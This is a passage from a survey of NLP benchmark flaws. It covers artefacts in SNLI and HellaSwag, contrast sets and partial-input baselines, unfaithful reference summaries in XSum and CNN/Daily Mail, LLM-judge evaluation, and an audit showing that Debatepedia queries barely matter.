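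Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, ran AFLite with 18 different adversaries. Stronger adversaries produced sets that were harder for the other models too, so the difficulty did not come only from weaknesses specific to one model. Similarly, BERT was the filter for HellaSwag and still had the highest score of any model tested at the dataset's release.

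The results were less reassuring for items that people had written to fool a particular model, known as the adversary. Phang and colleagues found that on two such benchmarks, ANLI and AdversarialQA, using a stronger adversary lowered scores generally but lowered the adversary's own score disproportionately. A ranking based on these items would place the adversary too low. A set that is equally hard for every model may still be hard for the wrong reason, as the disputed labels in the filtered SNLI suggest.

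### HellaSwag six years later

HellaSwag remained popular after models had caught up with people on it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, included it in the first version of its public leaderboard. Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, argued that nobody should use it in its current form. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, examine all 10,042 questions in the validation set:

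| Problem, as judged by Claude | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| At least one wrong ending is nonsense | 84.5% |
| The context is ungrammatical | 39.7% |
| Another ending is as good as the official answer | 21.1% |
| No ending is plausible | 4.1% |
| The official answer is wrong | 3.7% |

These judgments come from one model, and the creators partly intended the result in the top row, since they wanted people to find the wrong endings ridiculous. An absurd ending is a flaw only if it would be absurd after any context, because then it can be ruled out without reading the context.

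Chizhov and colleagues tested this by removing the context. On average, their models gave the same answer to 68% of the questions with and without it. They concluded that the context was not decisive for those questions, and that HellaSwag cannot accurately measure common-sense reasoning. They doubted that memorised test questions explained the result, because many of the unchanged answers were wrong.

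The 68% is weaker evidence against the benchmark than the accuracy scores. Qwen 2.5, a model with 32 billion parameters, answered 92% of the questions correctly with the context and 70% without it. Any model with those two scores must give the same correct answer with and without the context on at least 62% of the questions, even if it uses the context on every question. The 70% accuracy without the context shows that the endings still contain strong clues, despite a filter designed to remove them, while the 22-point gain shows that Qwen did use the context. For OLMo 2, a model of the same size, the context raised accuracy by 36 points, from 50% to 86%.

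The team released GoldenSwag, a cleaned subset of 1,525 questions. The smaller models scored below chance on it without the context, partly because the team had discarded every question that at least seven of its ten models answered correctly that way. Both GoldenSwag and HellaSwag were filtered against the models available when they were made.

### Editing items in pairs

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommended another repair in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. A benchmark's creators slightly edit some of its test items, usually changing the correct answer but leaving the clue in place. The edited versions of an item form its contrast set. The creators make these edits without using a model, because the results would otherwise reflect that model's weaknesses.

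One of their pairs comes from a test of whether systems can put events in order. The original sentence is "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut." The normal progression came after NASA picked her, and changing "once" to "before" reverses that order. A system that relies on some pattern in the other words will give both versions the same answer and get one of them wrong.

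Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, usually spending one to three minutes on each item. Model scores fell on all ten, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. On the four datasets where the researchers tested themselves, human scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, so the new items were not much harder for experts.

They also reported consistency, the share of sets in which a system gets the original and all the edited versions right. This is always lower than ordinary accuracy, because a system has more chances to fail. A useful comparison is the consistency expected if mistakes on the original and the edited item were unrelated, which is the product of the two accuracies. Four of the datasets with one edited version per item give these figures:

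| Dataset | Original items | Edited items | Both right | Expected if mistakes were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (is a film review positive?) | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% | 79.0% |
| PERSPECTRUM (does an argument support a claim?) | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% | 77.4% |
| ROPES (apply a described cause to a new situation) | 47.7% | 32.5% | 17.6% | 15.5% |
| UD English (which word does a phrase modify?) | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% | 29.8% |

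Only the last system falls far below the expected figure, as a system that usually gives the same answer would. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" modifies "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it modifies "demanded". The system tended to attach "with" to the same word in both sentences. For the other three datasets, the evidence of a problem is the lower accuracy on edited items, and low consistency adds little.

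Contrast sets can show that a model lacks a capability, but Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a good score does not prove the model has it, because an editor can try only a few of the possible changes to each example.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton used similar edits for training in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019). Workers revised either the premise or the hypothesis of SNLI items so that a different label became correct. When a worker revises the premise, the same hypothesis appears under two labels, so its wording no longer predicts the label. A hypothesis-only network's score fell from 69% to 44% after training on the combined data. Part of that fall probably came from having far fewer training items.

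Comparing training sets of equal size is fairer. A model trained on a mix of 8,300 original and revised items scored 67.1% on revised test items, while one trained on 8,300 original items scored 55.4%. On original test items, the model trained on the mix scored 4.3 points lower than the other. Some of the gain on revised items may come from learning how these workers revise sentences.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) identifies another weakness. Workers who rely on simple patterns will change only a few of the features that can affect a sentence's label, so a model trained on the pairs may neglect the rest.

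### A low score does not clear a dataset

To show that a repair had worked, or that a new dataset needed none, dataset creators usually reported a low partial-input score. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) constructed a dataset that passes this check but is trivial to solve.

They added a code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis of each SNLI item. The two words together determine the label:

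| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the premise** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **C in the premise** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **E in the premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so all three labels remain equally likely to a classifier that sees only the code word in the premise or only the one in the hypothesis. If the items consist only of these code words, both partial-input baselines score exactly at chance. A model given both sentences can still look up the pair and score 100% without understanding either sentence.

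No real dataset contains such a code, so Feng and colleagues looked for a milder version in SNLI. A BERT classifier given only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of its earlier errors. In one item it had previously got wrong, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". With the noun, the classifier correctly chose contradiction, apparently because children in SNLI's training captions tend to smile at cameras.

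Feng and colleagues consider the noun useless to a person, so they count the gain as an artefact. That is debatable, because people usually smile for photographs, and a reader forced to guess might use that fact. Their constructed dataset still proves their logical point, that a dataset can contain artefacts even when partial-input baselines fail. SWAG is a practical case, because its filter included partial-input classifiers and BERT solved it soon afterwards.

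### A high score does not convict a model

The converse mistake is to assume that a model ignored the premise just because it could have. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this assumption on RoBERTa in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. RoBERTa scored 70% on SNLI from the hypothesis alone and 91% with both sentences.

They selected test items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting classifier had labelled correctly, because these were the most likely to contain clues. They then rewrote each premise so that a different label became correct, leaving the hypothesis unchanged. In one item, the hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the original premise, she walks the ox in a green field, so the label is contradiction. In the new premise, she sits on the ox as it carries her through the Sahara, which changes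 the label to entailment.

One researcher edited 300 SNLI items, 50 for each possible change of label, and the other labelled them without seeing the intended answer. A model that relied on the clue in the hypothesis would keep giving the old label and be wrong. RoBERTa, with no further training, had these scores on the edited items:

| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
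|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is 73%, while a word-counting classifier given both sentences scored 16%. On another 300 items, from a related task with two labels, RoBERTa scored about 75%. It had clearly learned to use the premise, even though its training data would have let it get many items right without the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger compare it to a person who may learn to do a task properly even from examples that would allow cheating.

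Their paper's title goes further than these results. They write that accuracy was consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% when a neutral item became an entailment, possibly because the extra details typical of neutral hypotheses still swayed the model. The average is also 18 points below RoBERTa's ordinary score. Some of this gap reflects debatable labels, since the two researchers' level of agreement implies that they chose the same label for roughly 85% of the items. The clues may account for some of the rest.

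### Should any single word predict the answer?

Both sides of this exchange assume that researchers can recognise a clue when they find one. "Nobody" should not signal contradiction, but it is less obvious whether "amazing" should signal a positive film review. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed that no single word in a test of language understanding should carry any information about the label. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. "Amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and a competent reader works out the meaning from the combination of words. Gardner and colleagues accept that the word is useful for sorting reviews, but their rule is meant for testing whether a machine understands them.

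The rule leads to a statistical test. If a word occurs n times, and a share p̂ of those occurrences carry a particular label, then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀ × (1 − p₀) / n)

where p₀ is the share expected if the word were uninformative, or 1/3 for a balanced set with three labels. Suppose a word occurs in 400 items and 200 of them carry one label:

z = (0.5 − 0.333) / √(0.222 / 400) ≈ 7

A word that occurs in four items, two of them with that label, has a z of only 0.7. Both words have the same pointwise mutual information unless researchers correct for rare words. SNLI has about 28,000 different words, and some would look suspicious by chance, so Gardner and colleagues set a very strict significance level, equivalent to a z of about 5.

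Many SNLI words exceed this threshold, including common words like "for" and "to", which are associated with the neutral label. But the test measures how certain a deviation is, not how large. A word that occurs 400 times is flagged only if at least 45% of its occurrences have the same label, while for a word that occurs 40,000 times, 34.5% is enough. A flagged word may therefore be almost useless as a shortcut on its own.

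Gardner and colleagues also explain why collecting more data does not help. Suppose 200 draft reviews contain "amazing", half of them positive, and writers discard one in five of the negative ones because the word feels out of place. That leaves 180 reviews, of which 100 (55.6%) are positive. A dataset ten times larger will have the same imbalance, and the test will detect it more easily.

To test whether such words affect models, they gave fine-tuned models single words with no other text. For a model trained on SNLI, the words most strongly tied to a label raised that label's probability by 8 to 15 points more than the words least tied to it. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural, so the effect in a full sentence may differ.

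Their analysis found that, under strong assumptions, editing examples to make pairs removes word clues if the edits change the label about half the time. In the contrast set for BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, the typical figure was 43%, and nearly all the word clues disappeared. In the film-review set, every edit changed the label, and the clues were as strong as before. An editor who makes a negative review positive will replace "terrible" with "wonderful", and each word still appears with its usual label. A system that counts positive words could pass both versions, which may be why scores on the film reviews fell by less than 10 points.

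### The case against full balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky replied that balancing words is at once too little and, if taken further, too much. Their example is a tiny training set for judging sentiment:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Each word appears once with each label, so the set satisfies the rule. A model can still memorise the four pairs without learning what "not" does. It might then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". To prevent this, the creators would have to balance pairs of words as well, then groups of three, and so on. But "not bad" is positive, so balancing it would mean giving half of its occurrences the wrong label, and a model could then learn nothing from the pair. Balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text removes all the information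 in the dataset.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that a perfectly balanced dataset would be desirable. Readers constantly fill gaps with default assumptions, such as that a person who receives a gift is happy. The assumption is sometimes false, but a model without it would understand less. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather give models richer contexts, including negation and sarcasm, and let them decline to answer when a text is unclear. A RoBERTa model they tested classified the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" as positive with 99.99% confidence, although the writer could equally have been disappointed. They also suggest replacing large-scale fine-tuning with prompting.

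Their objection is much stronger for training data than for test data. A model can learn from ordinary text that gifts make people happy, and a test can still include someone who dislikes a present, to check whether the model handles the exception. Gardner and colleagues were mainly concerned with testing, though they presumed that balanced data would be good for training too. For a test, the harder problem is that balancing single words leaves other shortcuts open, as the table shows.

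### Which inferences hold

To find out whether a model uses a clue, researchers have to change the model's input. Srikanth and Rudinger changed the correct answer and kept the clue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) studies AI judges that look for the error in an agent's record of its work. It moves one clue and leaves the error in place, so any change in the judge's answer must come from the clue. The two designs complement each other because a model can use the context and still give some weight to a clue.

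A high partial-input score means that the items contain information about the answer that does not depend on the missing part, so a good result on the benchmark is weaker evidence of the skill. Srikanth and Rudinger showed that a model given the full input does not necessarily ignore that part. Feng and colleagues showed that a low score rules out only the patterns that a particular classifier could have learned from the part it received. Gardner and colleagues showed that even slight biases in how people write items produce word clues that more data will not remove. Schwartz and Stanovsky showed that balancing those words does not guarantee a clean dataset, and that balancing every combination of words would leave nothing to learn.

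## 2018 to 2024: news summaries as faulty reference answers

The clues in SNLI and HellaSwag came from the way people or models wrote the items. The large summarisation benchmarks instead used text that was already on the web and could pass for a summary. This provided hundreds of thousands of items with little effort, whereas people had spent hours on each reference summary for DUC. But journalists had written these texts for visitors to a news site, and nobody had checked that a system could produce them from the article alone.

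### Bullet points and opening sentences

*Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* (2016) turned DeepMind's news questions into the CNN/Daily Mail summarisation benchmark by using all of an article's bullet points, whole and in order, as the reference summary. The benchmark has about 287,000 training items. The articles average 766 words and the references 53.

*Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced XSum, a benchmark meant to prevent systems from passing by copying sentences. Many BBC articles open with a sentence that sums up the story. The researchers removed that sentence from 226,711 articles, used it as the reference, and gave systems the rest. In one item, the reference reports that a light aircraft killed a man and a child in an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal. The remaining text mentions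 a beach south-west of Lisbon, a middle-aged man and a young girl, so a system has to generalise. About 36% of the words in XSum references do not occur in the article, compared with 17% for CNN/Daily Mail.

### Copying the first three sentences

Journalists usually put the most important facts first, so the simplest summariser, known as lead-3, copies the first three sentences. Lead-3 scored 40.3 on ROUGE-1 on CNN/Daily Mail, while the best neural network in *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) scored 39.5. The network also did better when it read only the first 400 or so words of an article instead of the first 800.

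Two years later, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) collected the output of 13 systems for *Neural Text Summarization*. The systems' ROUGE-1 scores ranged from 39.5 to 41.6, and five were below the score of lead-3, which copies the first three sentences of each article. The team then replaced the references with those three sentences and scored the same summaries again. The scores rose to between 52 and 79. Some of that rise is inevitable, because two texts that copy from the same article will share wording, but the systems were clearly relying heavily on the opening.

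Relying on a sentence's position to judge its importance is partly justified in news. When people marked the important sentences in 100 of the articles, nearly 60% of their choices were in the first third of the article. The benchmark therefore tests summarising where position is a good guide to importance. Kryściński and colleagues point out that this would not hold for books or legal documents.

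Systems could, in principle, have scored much higher than lead-3. Narayan and colleagues used the references to find the best possible sentences to copy, and these scored 55.1 on the Daily Mail articles, against 40.7 for the opening sentences. But a system without the reference may be unable to identify those sentences. Kryściński and colleagues had five people summarise each of 100 articles and highlight the sentences they had used. The articles averaged about 17 sentences, and at least three of the five people agreed on an average of only 0.63 sentences per article. When the summary had to answer three given questions, that average rose to 1.39. NIST had hoped to increase agreement in this way when it gave everyone in DUC the same query.

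When an article has only one reference summary, a good summary can get a ROUGE score of zero. See and colleagues give an example in which the reference is "cnn investigation uncovers the business inside a human smuggling ring" and an equally valid summary, "smugglers profit from desperate migrants", shares no words with it. They suggest that ROUGE therefore rewards safe choices, such as copying the start of the article word for word.

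Kryściński and colleagues used simple text patterns to search the CNN/Daily Mail test references, and found stray links, leftover web code and other text that doesn't belong in a summary in 4.2% of them, or about 480. One reference about the footballer Michael Carrick ends with an invitation to read about a Christmas party.

### Details that the article does not contain

XSum removes each news article's opening sentence and uses it as the reference summary. Copying the first remaining sentence scores only 16.3. Narayan and colleagues took this as evidence that their benchmark favours copying less, but the original opening sentence was no longer there to copy. Removing it also created a new problem, because an opening sentence often introduces names, dates and job titles that the rest of the article does not repeat.

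Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, measured how often summaries contain information that the article does not support. They took 500 XSum test articles, each with its reference summary and the summaries of four systems trained on XSum. Three trained annotators compared each of the 2,500 summaries with its article, marked any unsupported words, and recorded whether those words distorted something in the article or added something new.

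All three annotators marked at least one of the same words as unsupported in 76.9% of the references. Additions appeared in 73.1% of the references and distortions in 7.4%. The systems' summaries were similar overall, with unsupported words in 73.1% to 79.3% of them.

A single unsupported word was enough to put a reference in the 76.9%, so the figure doesn't mean that most references are largely invented. For example, one reference mentions the "2016" London mayoral election, but the article does not give the year. Maynez and colleagues assumed the references were true without checking them. They also consider correct background knowledge acceptable in a summary.

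Most of the systems' additions were incorrect. Annotators who could search the web unanimously judged 7.8% of the best system's summaries to be unsupported but true, or about one in nine of its unsupported summaries. Requiring unanimity makes this a low estimate, because it counts every disputed summary as false.

ROUGE gives systems a reason to add such details anyway. News benchmarks usually report its F1 version. If a summary has *a* words, the reference has *b* words, and they share *m* of them, then

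F1 = 2m / (a + b)

Suppose the system adds one more word, which has probability p of matching another word in the reference. The expected score becomes 2(m + p) / (a + b + 1), which is higher than before whenever

p > F1 / 2

The best system in the study had an average ROUGE-1 score of 38.4 out of 100. At that level, adding a word raises the expected score if the word has more than a 19% chance of matching, even if it is otherwise false. A model trained on a lot of news can often guess a year or a politician's party more reliably than that. One system's summary of the mayoral article got the candidate's surname and party wrong but included "2016". It scored 42.4, above the best system's average.

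Models can also learn to write unfaithful summaries from the references in a prompt. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, tested a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Raters judged 97% of its XSum summaries faithful to the article when the prompt contained only an instruction, but 77% when it also included five XSum articles with their references. Adding five CNN/Daily Mail examples barely changed the figure for that benchmark (99% to 98%), so the XSum references are the most likely cause of the drop.

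### An audit of 600 references

In *How well do you know your summarization datasets?*, Tejaswin, Naik and Liu (2021) manually audited CNN/Daily Mail, XSum and Gigaword, a benchmark in which systems write a headline for a passage of about 30 words. They read 200 items from each and gave every item one of six labels. Three labels were for faults: the reference was incomplete or irrelevant, it named something absent from the source ("entity missing"), or it relied on some other idea absent from the source ("evidence missing"). The other three recorded whether a sound item required copying, paraphrase or inference. Fault labels took priority over the other three.

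| What the auditors found | Gigaword | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference incomplete or irrelevant | about 14% | 0% | 1% |
| Entity or evidence missing | about 31% | 18% | 54% |
| Sound, mostly copied | 24.5% | 18% | 0% |
| Sound, needs paraphrase or inference | 31% | 64% | 45% |

In one Gigaword item, the source text describes the United States rugby team beating Uruguay 21–16, but the reference summary is "London testing, please ignore." A system's summary that correctly reported the result shared no words with the reference.

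For XSum, the audit found faults in 55% of the references, while Maynez and colleagues found them in 76.9%. With samples of 200 and 500, the gap is too large to be chance, so the two teams probably used different criteria. Maynez and colleagues count "President Obama" as unsupported if the article mentions Obama and the presidency without connecting them. The auditors might have called that an inference. Even within the audit, the two people who labelled each item initially agreed on only 68% to 73% of items. By either count, more than half of the XSum references contain something that a system faithful to the article would leave out. CNN/Daily Mail has far fewer faulty references, and nearly two-thirds of its items do require rewording or inference.

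### How many documents a summary needs

Benchmarks for summarising several documents at once are supposed to test whether a system can combine them. Wolhandler, Cattan and colleagues (2022), in *How "Multi" is Multi-Document Summarization?*, devised a measure of how much combining the references call for:

1. Software breaks the reference and the documents into short statements, and a language model matches those that give the same information.
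2. A program picks the document that covers the most statements in the reference.
3. It adds the document that covers the most of what is left, and repeats this until it has used them all.
4. After each addition, it records the share of the statements still uncovered.

Statements that no document supports are left out of the calculation. The "dispersion" score is the sum of the uncovered shares, divided by 10 to keep the scale the same for every benchmark:

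dispersion = (1/10) × Σ (1 − cov_k)

Here cov_k is the share of the reference that the first k chosen documents cover. The published scores appear to be the formula's result multiplied by 100. People had matched the statements by hand for nine clusters of four articles from the MultiNews benchmark. In these clusters, one article covered 70% of the reference and two covered 95%. If a third covered the rest, the score would be 100 × (0.30 + 0.05) / 10, or 3.5.

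| Benchmark | Documents per cluster | Reference length (words, approx.) | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| WCEP-10 | 10 | 28 | 0.1 |
| MultiNews | 2.8 | 218 | 1.8 |
| TAC 2008–2011 | 10 | 100 | 5.4 |
| DUC 2001–2002 | 10 | 235 | 10.2 |
| DUC 2005 | 30 | 250 | 13.4 |
| DUC 2006–2007 | 25 | 250 | 16.5 |

In WCEP-10, one article nearly always contains everything in the reference. Short references need fewer sources, but length doesn't explain the low score of MultiNews. The small number of articles explains part of it, because a cluster of three can score at most 10 even if each article contributes equally, but 1.8 is far below that limit. The DUC sets score highest, which makes them a comparatively good test of combining sources, but they were a poor test of focus because a summariser could do fairly well on them without the query.

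Wolhandler and colleagues also trained a summariser on only the single best document in each cluster and tested it the same way. On ROUGE-2, it did as well as a summariser given every document on MultiNews (19.5 against 19.4) and nearly as well on WCEP-10 (24.8 against 25.0), but worse on DUC (7.0 against 8.7). The comparison favours the single-document summariser, because the researchers used the reference summary to choose its document. A real system would have to choose without the reference, and might need the other documents to tell which facts matter.

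A low score is not always a fault, either. *OpenAsp* (2023), a benchmark of summaries that each cover one aspect of a topic, reports a dispersion of 2.9 and notes that some of its summaries depend on picking information out of particular documents. This skill is reasonable to test, as long as nobody describes it as combining sources.

### Raters who preferred the models

When the leading systems were fine-tuned on the references, they shared many of the references' faults, so ROUGE was comparing summaries with references that had similar flaws. This changed with prompted models. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) showed people three summaries of the same article, written by GPT-3, BRIO and T0. BRIO is fine-tuned on a single benchmark's references, while T0 was trained on many tasks, including these benchmarks. The 200 articles were new,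 so GPT-3 could not have seen them in training. By majority vote, GPT-3's summary was among the best for 58% of the CNN articles and 57% of the BBC articles, compared with 36% and 20% for BRIO's.

ROUGE gave the opposite result. On 500 XSum test articles, BRIO scored 41.0 on ROUGE-L and GPT-3 scored 20.6. On CNN articles, the scores were 31.4 and 24.7. The ROUGE scores and human ratings came from different articles, but that is unlikely to explain differences this large. BRIO was also trained on BBC articles without their opening sentences, and about 30% of its summaries of complete articles were very poor. BRIO lost the vote even though the researchers had repaired or replaced these summaries beforehand.

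Goyal and colleagues compared GPT-3 with systems that imitate the references. Zhang and colleagues had people rate the references themselves, on 100 articles from each benchmark. Faithfulness is the share of summaries that raters judged consistent with the article, and relevance is on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | CNN/Daily Mail: faithfulness | Relevance | XSum: faithfulness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
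| Reference summaries | 84% | 3.94 | 37% | 3.00 |
| Pegasus, fine-tuned on the references | 97% | 4.38 | 57% | 3.85 |
| GPT-3, instruction only | 99% | 4.60 | 97% | 4.28 |

Even Pegasus got better ratings than the references it had learned from. Across the systems in the study, ROUGE-L scores still correlated fairly well with raters' judgments of relevance on CNN/Daily Mail (rank correlation 0.72). On XSum, their correlation with faithfulness was −0.27, so systems with higher scores tended to produce less faithful summaries.

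Zhang and colleagues paid freelancers to summarise 100 of the articles, and raters liked those summaries about as much as GPT-3's, so it would be wrong to conclude that GPT-3 had overtaken human writers. On XSum, ROUGE-L had a much more positive correlation with faithfulness when the freelancers' summaries were used as references. The scraped references were therefore a large part of the problem, but better references may not solve it completely. Kryściński and colleagues had found that adding up to nine more human summaries per article did not improve ROUGE's agreement with raters, though their 13 systems were so similar in quality that they would have been hard for any metric to separate.

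### Scoring without references

Some researchers have kept the old metrics and replaced the references. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) uses summaries written by large language models as its references, because people rate them higher than the scraped ones. This removes the stray links and most of the unsupported details. But it also rewards small models for resembling the large ones, and a better summary with different content would still lose points.

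The more radical change is to drop references and have a language model judge the summary against the article. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) prompts the judge to explain its reasoning, then answer true or false to whether the summary is comprehensive, concise, coherent and independent. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) gives each judge the source and six anonymous summaries in random order. The random order guards against favouring whichever summary comes first. Anonymity is meant to stop judges from favouring their own summaries, though a model might still recognise its own style.

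A judge that reads the article can penalise a guessed date that ROUGE would reward, so this method addresses the worst fault of XSum. A given judge may not detect such details, and developers now test whether it does. *Thomson* (2026) includes 1,250 items, based on the annotations of Maynez and colleagues, in which a model must classify an XSum summary as faithful or unfaithful to its article.

References can still influence metrics that don't use them at scoring time. Goyal and colleagues tried several older reference-free metrics, and none matched the human ranking of GPT-3, BRIO and T0 on both CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. Some of those metrics took their standard for a good summary from the scraped references. Researchers had checked the others only on fine-tuned systems.

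The same concern applies to the evidence for today's LLM judges. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (October 2026) compares 17 small open models with human raters on 1,600 summaries from *SummEval* (2020). Sixteen systems from 2020 or earlier produced those summaries from 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles, so a judge's agreement with people on them is weak evidence of how it will rate the output of current models. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) adds that judges are sensitive to prompt wording and changes of subject matter, and that most research on them uses news. Human comparison remains a practical check, since *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* (2024) found that about 50 news articles are enough to show a preference between systems.

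A new scoring method also doesn't change the articles. If the first three sentences of a news story cover its main points, a system that copies them deserves a good score from any judge, but that score is little evidence of how well the system would summarise a contract. Maynez and colleagues noted an extreme form of this problem. If a metric checks only whether the article supports the summary, a system can satisfy it every time by copying the article's first sentence.

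## 2021 to 2023: the audit of Debatepedia

Debatepedia's reference summaries, like those of the news benchmarks, came from text that was already on the web. But each item also had a query that the summary was supposed to answer. In 2021, a team at York University in Toronto removed the queries, retrained its summariser and found that the scores hardly changed. The team then read 100 items to find out why.

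### From debate page to benchmark

Nema and colleagues took their items from 663 debates in 53 overlapping categories, such as law, health and religion. A debate page has about five questions, with about four arguments under each. Each argument has a one-line headline and a supporting paragraph. The researchers used the question as the query, the paragraph as the document and the headline as the reference summary. They counted 12,695 items, though later papers give 13,573 or 13,719.

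This layout suggests a problem. A headline sums up the paragraph below it, but the question is a heading for a whole group of paragraphs, and the site's contributors did not have to write headlines that answered it. Each paragraph also seems to belong to only one question, so the dataset would rarely pair the same document with two queries that call for different summaries.

Nema and colleagues' experiment nevertheless appeared to show that the queries mattered. A neural network given only the document scored 13.73 on ROUGE-1. Adding a component that processed the query raised the score to 20.87, and letting the network change how much weight it gave each query word as it generated the summary raised it to 29.28.

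But these models were weak summarisers. Even the last of them repeated words in about 498 of 1,268 test summaries, and its summary of a paragraph on fuel-cell safety began "hydrogen is hydrogen hydrogen hydrogen". A model this weak can gain a lot from a query that only names the topic. It may also have been trained on the same query. The researchers used 80% of the documents for training, and about four documents share each query. If they split the documents at random, most test queries would also have appeared in the training set, with similar headlines.

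### Removing the query

Laskar, Hoque and Huang (2021), in *Domain Adaptation with Pre-trained Transformers for Query Focused Abstractive Text Summarization*, started with a much better summariser, BERTSUM, which is based on BERT and had already been trained on XSum. They fine-tuned it on Debatepedia with the query placed in front of each document, then fine-tuned it again without the queries. This is a query ablation, in which researchers remove the query, retrain or rerun the system, and compare the scores.

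As a control, they did the same with MS MARCO, a collection of search-engine questions. Each item in their version has a passage containing the answer and a reference answer that a person wrote.

| | Debatepedia: ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | MS MARCO: ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the query | 57.96 | 45.20 | 57.05 | 78.39 |
| Without the query | 56.82 | 44.66 | 56.07 | 61.50 |

Removing the query lowered ROUGE-1 by 1.14 points on Debatepedia, which was not statistically significant, but lowered ROUGE-L by almost 17 points on MS MARCO, the control, which was. The objection raised about DUC, that the systems used queries badly, therefore does not apply here, because this system clearly could use queries when they were useful. On Debatepedia, it also scored well above the best network that Nema and colleagues had trained with queries (41.26), even though it had none.

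The Debatepedia scores measure recall, which favours long summaries. An earlier system had reached 53.1 on ROUGE-1 by writing summaries about ten times longer than required. The York system's precision was about as high as its recall, so it did not get its score by writing overlong summaries.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Laskar and colleagues tested a version of the model that processed the query without access to the document. On MS MARCO, this reduced ROUGE-L from 78.39 to 72.25. On Debatepedia, the two versions' scores differed by 0.01, as would be expected if the model relied little on the query.

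The contrast with MS MARCO probably exaggerates the difference between the datasets. Many MS MARCO answers are full sentences that repeat the question's wording, so a model that has not seen the question lacks those words as well as the question's guidance on what to focus on. The small average gain on Debatepedia could also come from a minority of items in which the query matters a good deal. If the query added 12 points to one item in ten and nothing to the others, the average gain would be 1.2 points, about what the team observed. The ablation is therefore good evidence that most of the queries made little difference, but it cannot identify any exceptions or explain why the other queries mattered so little.

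### Reading 100 items

For that, Laskar and colleagues drew 100 items at random and read them. They reported three findings, with an example of each:

| Finding | Share | Query | Document, in brief | Reference summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The query is unrelated to the document or the summary | 52% | "Does an MBA enhance leadership skills?" | Business school may improve some skills, but case studies won't turn anyone into a leader | "PhD will not improve cm factors of leaders." |
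| The query is a yes-or-no question | 70% | "Is investing in new technologies desirable?" | Students will neglect their thinking and rely too much on technology | "Spending cash on technologies is a waste." |
| The query is relevant, but the summary is generic | 81% | "Is merit-based pay fair?" | Merit pay tempts teachers to cheat on test scores, and the resulting pay differences would be unfair | "Merit pay motivates teachers to cheat on test-scoring." |

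The merit pay example shows the benchmark's flaw most clearly. Anyone who summarised that paragraph without a query would mention cheating. The paragraph's last sentence answers the query directly, but the reference omits it. A system that wrote "Merit pay would not be fair" would match only two of the reference's eight words, so it would get a low ROUGE score even though it answered the query.

The number of yes-or-no questions is a weaker criticism, because a one-line summary can answer a question like "Does algae biofuel take up too much land?" and give a reason. A yes-or-no question becomes useless when the paragraph makes only one point, for one side, since the summary will then be the same whatever the question was.

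The MBA example is puzzling because the query seems relevant. It is about whether an MBA improves leadership, and the document is an argument that business school does not make people leaders. The fault appears to be in the text. The document contains the phrase "if you weren't died one", where "died" should surely be "born", and "PhD" in the reference looks like a substitute for "MBA". Perhaps some automatic processing swapped the words. If the auditors counted other garbled items in the same way, the 52% combines two faults, and new queries would fix only one of them.

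The 81% is also unclear, because the table does not say what it is a share of. If it is a share of the 48 items with a relevant query, it comes to about 39 items, which leaves nine in which the query could have shaped the summary. The paper's text also allows the reading that 81 of all 100 summaries were generic, whether or not the query was relevant, which leaves at most 19. On either reading, the query could have made a difference in fewer than one item in five, which fits the result of the ablation.

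### Short documents

Laskar and colleagues blame much of this on length. At 66.4 words, the average document is perhaps three or four sentences long.

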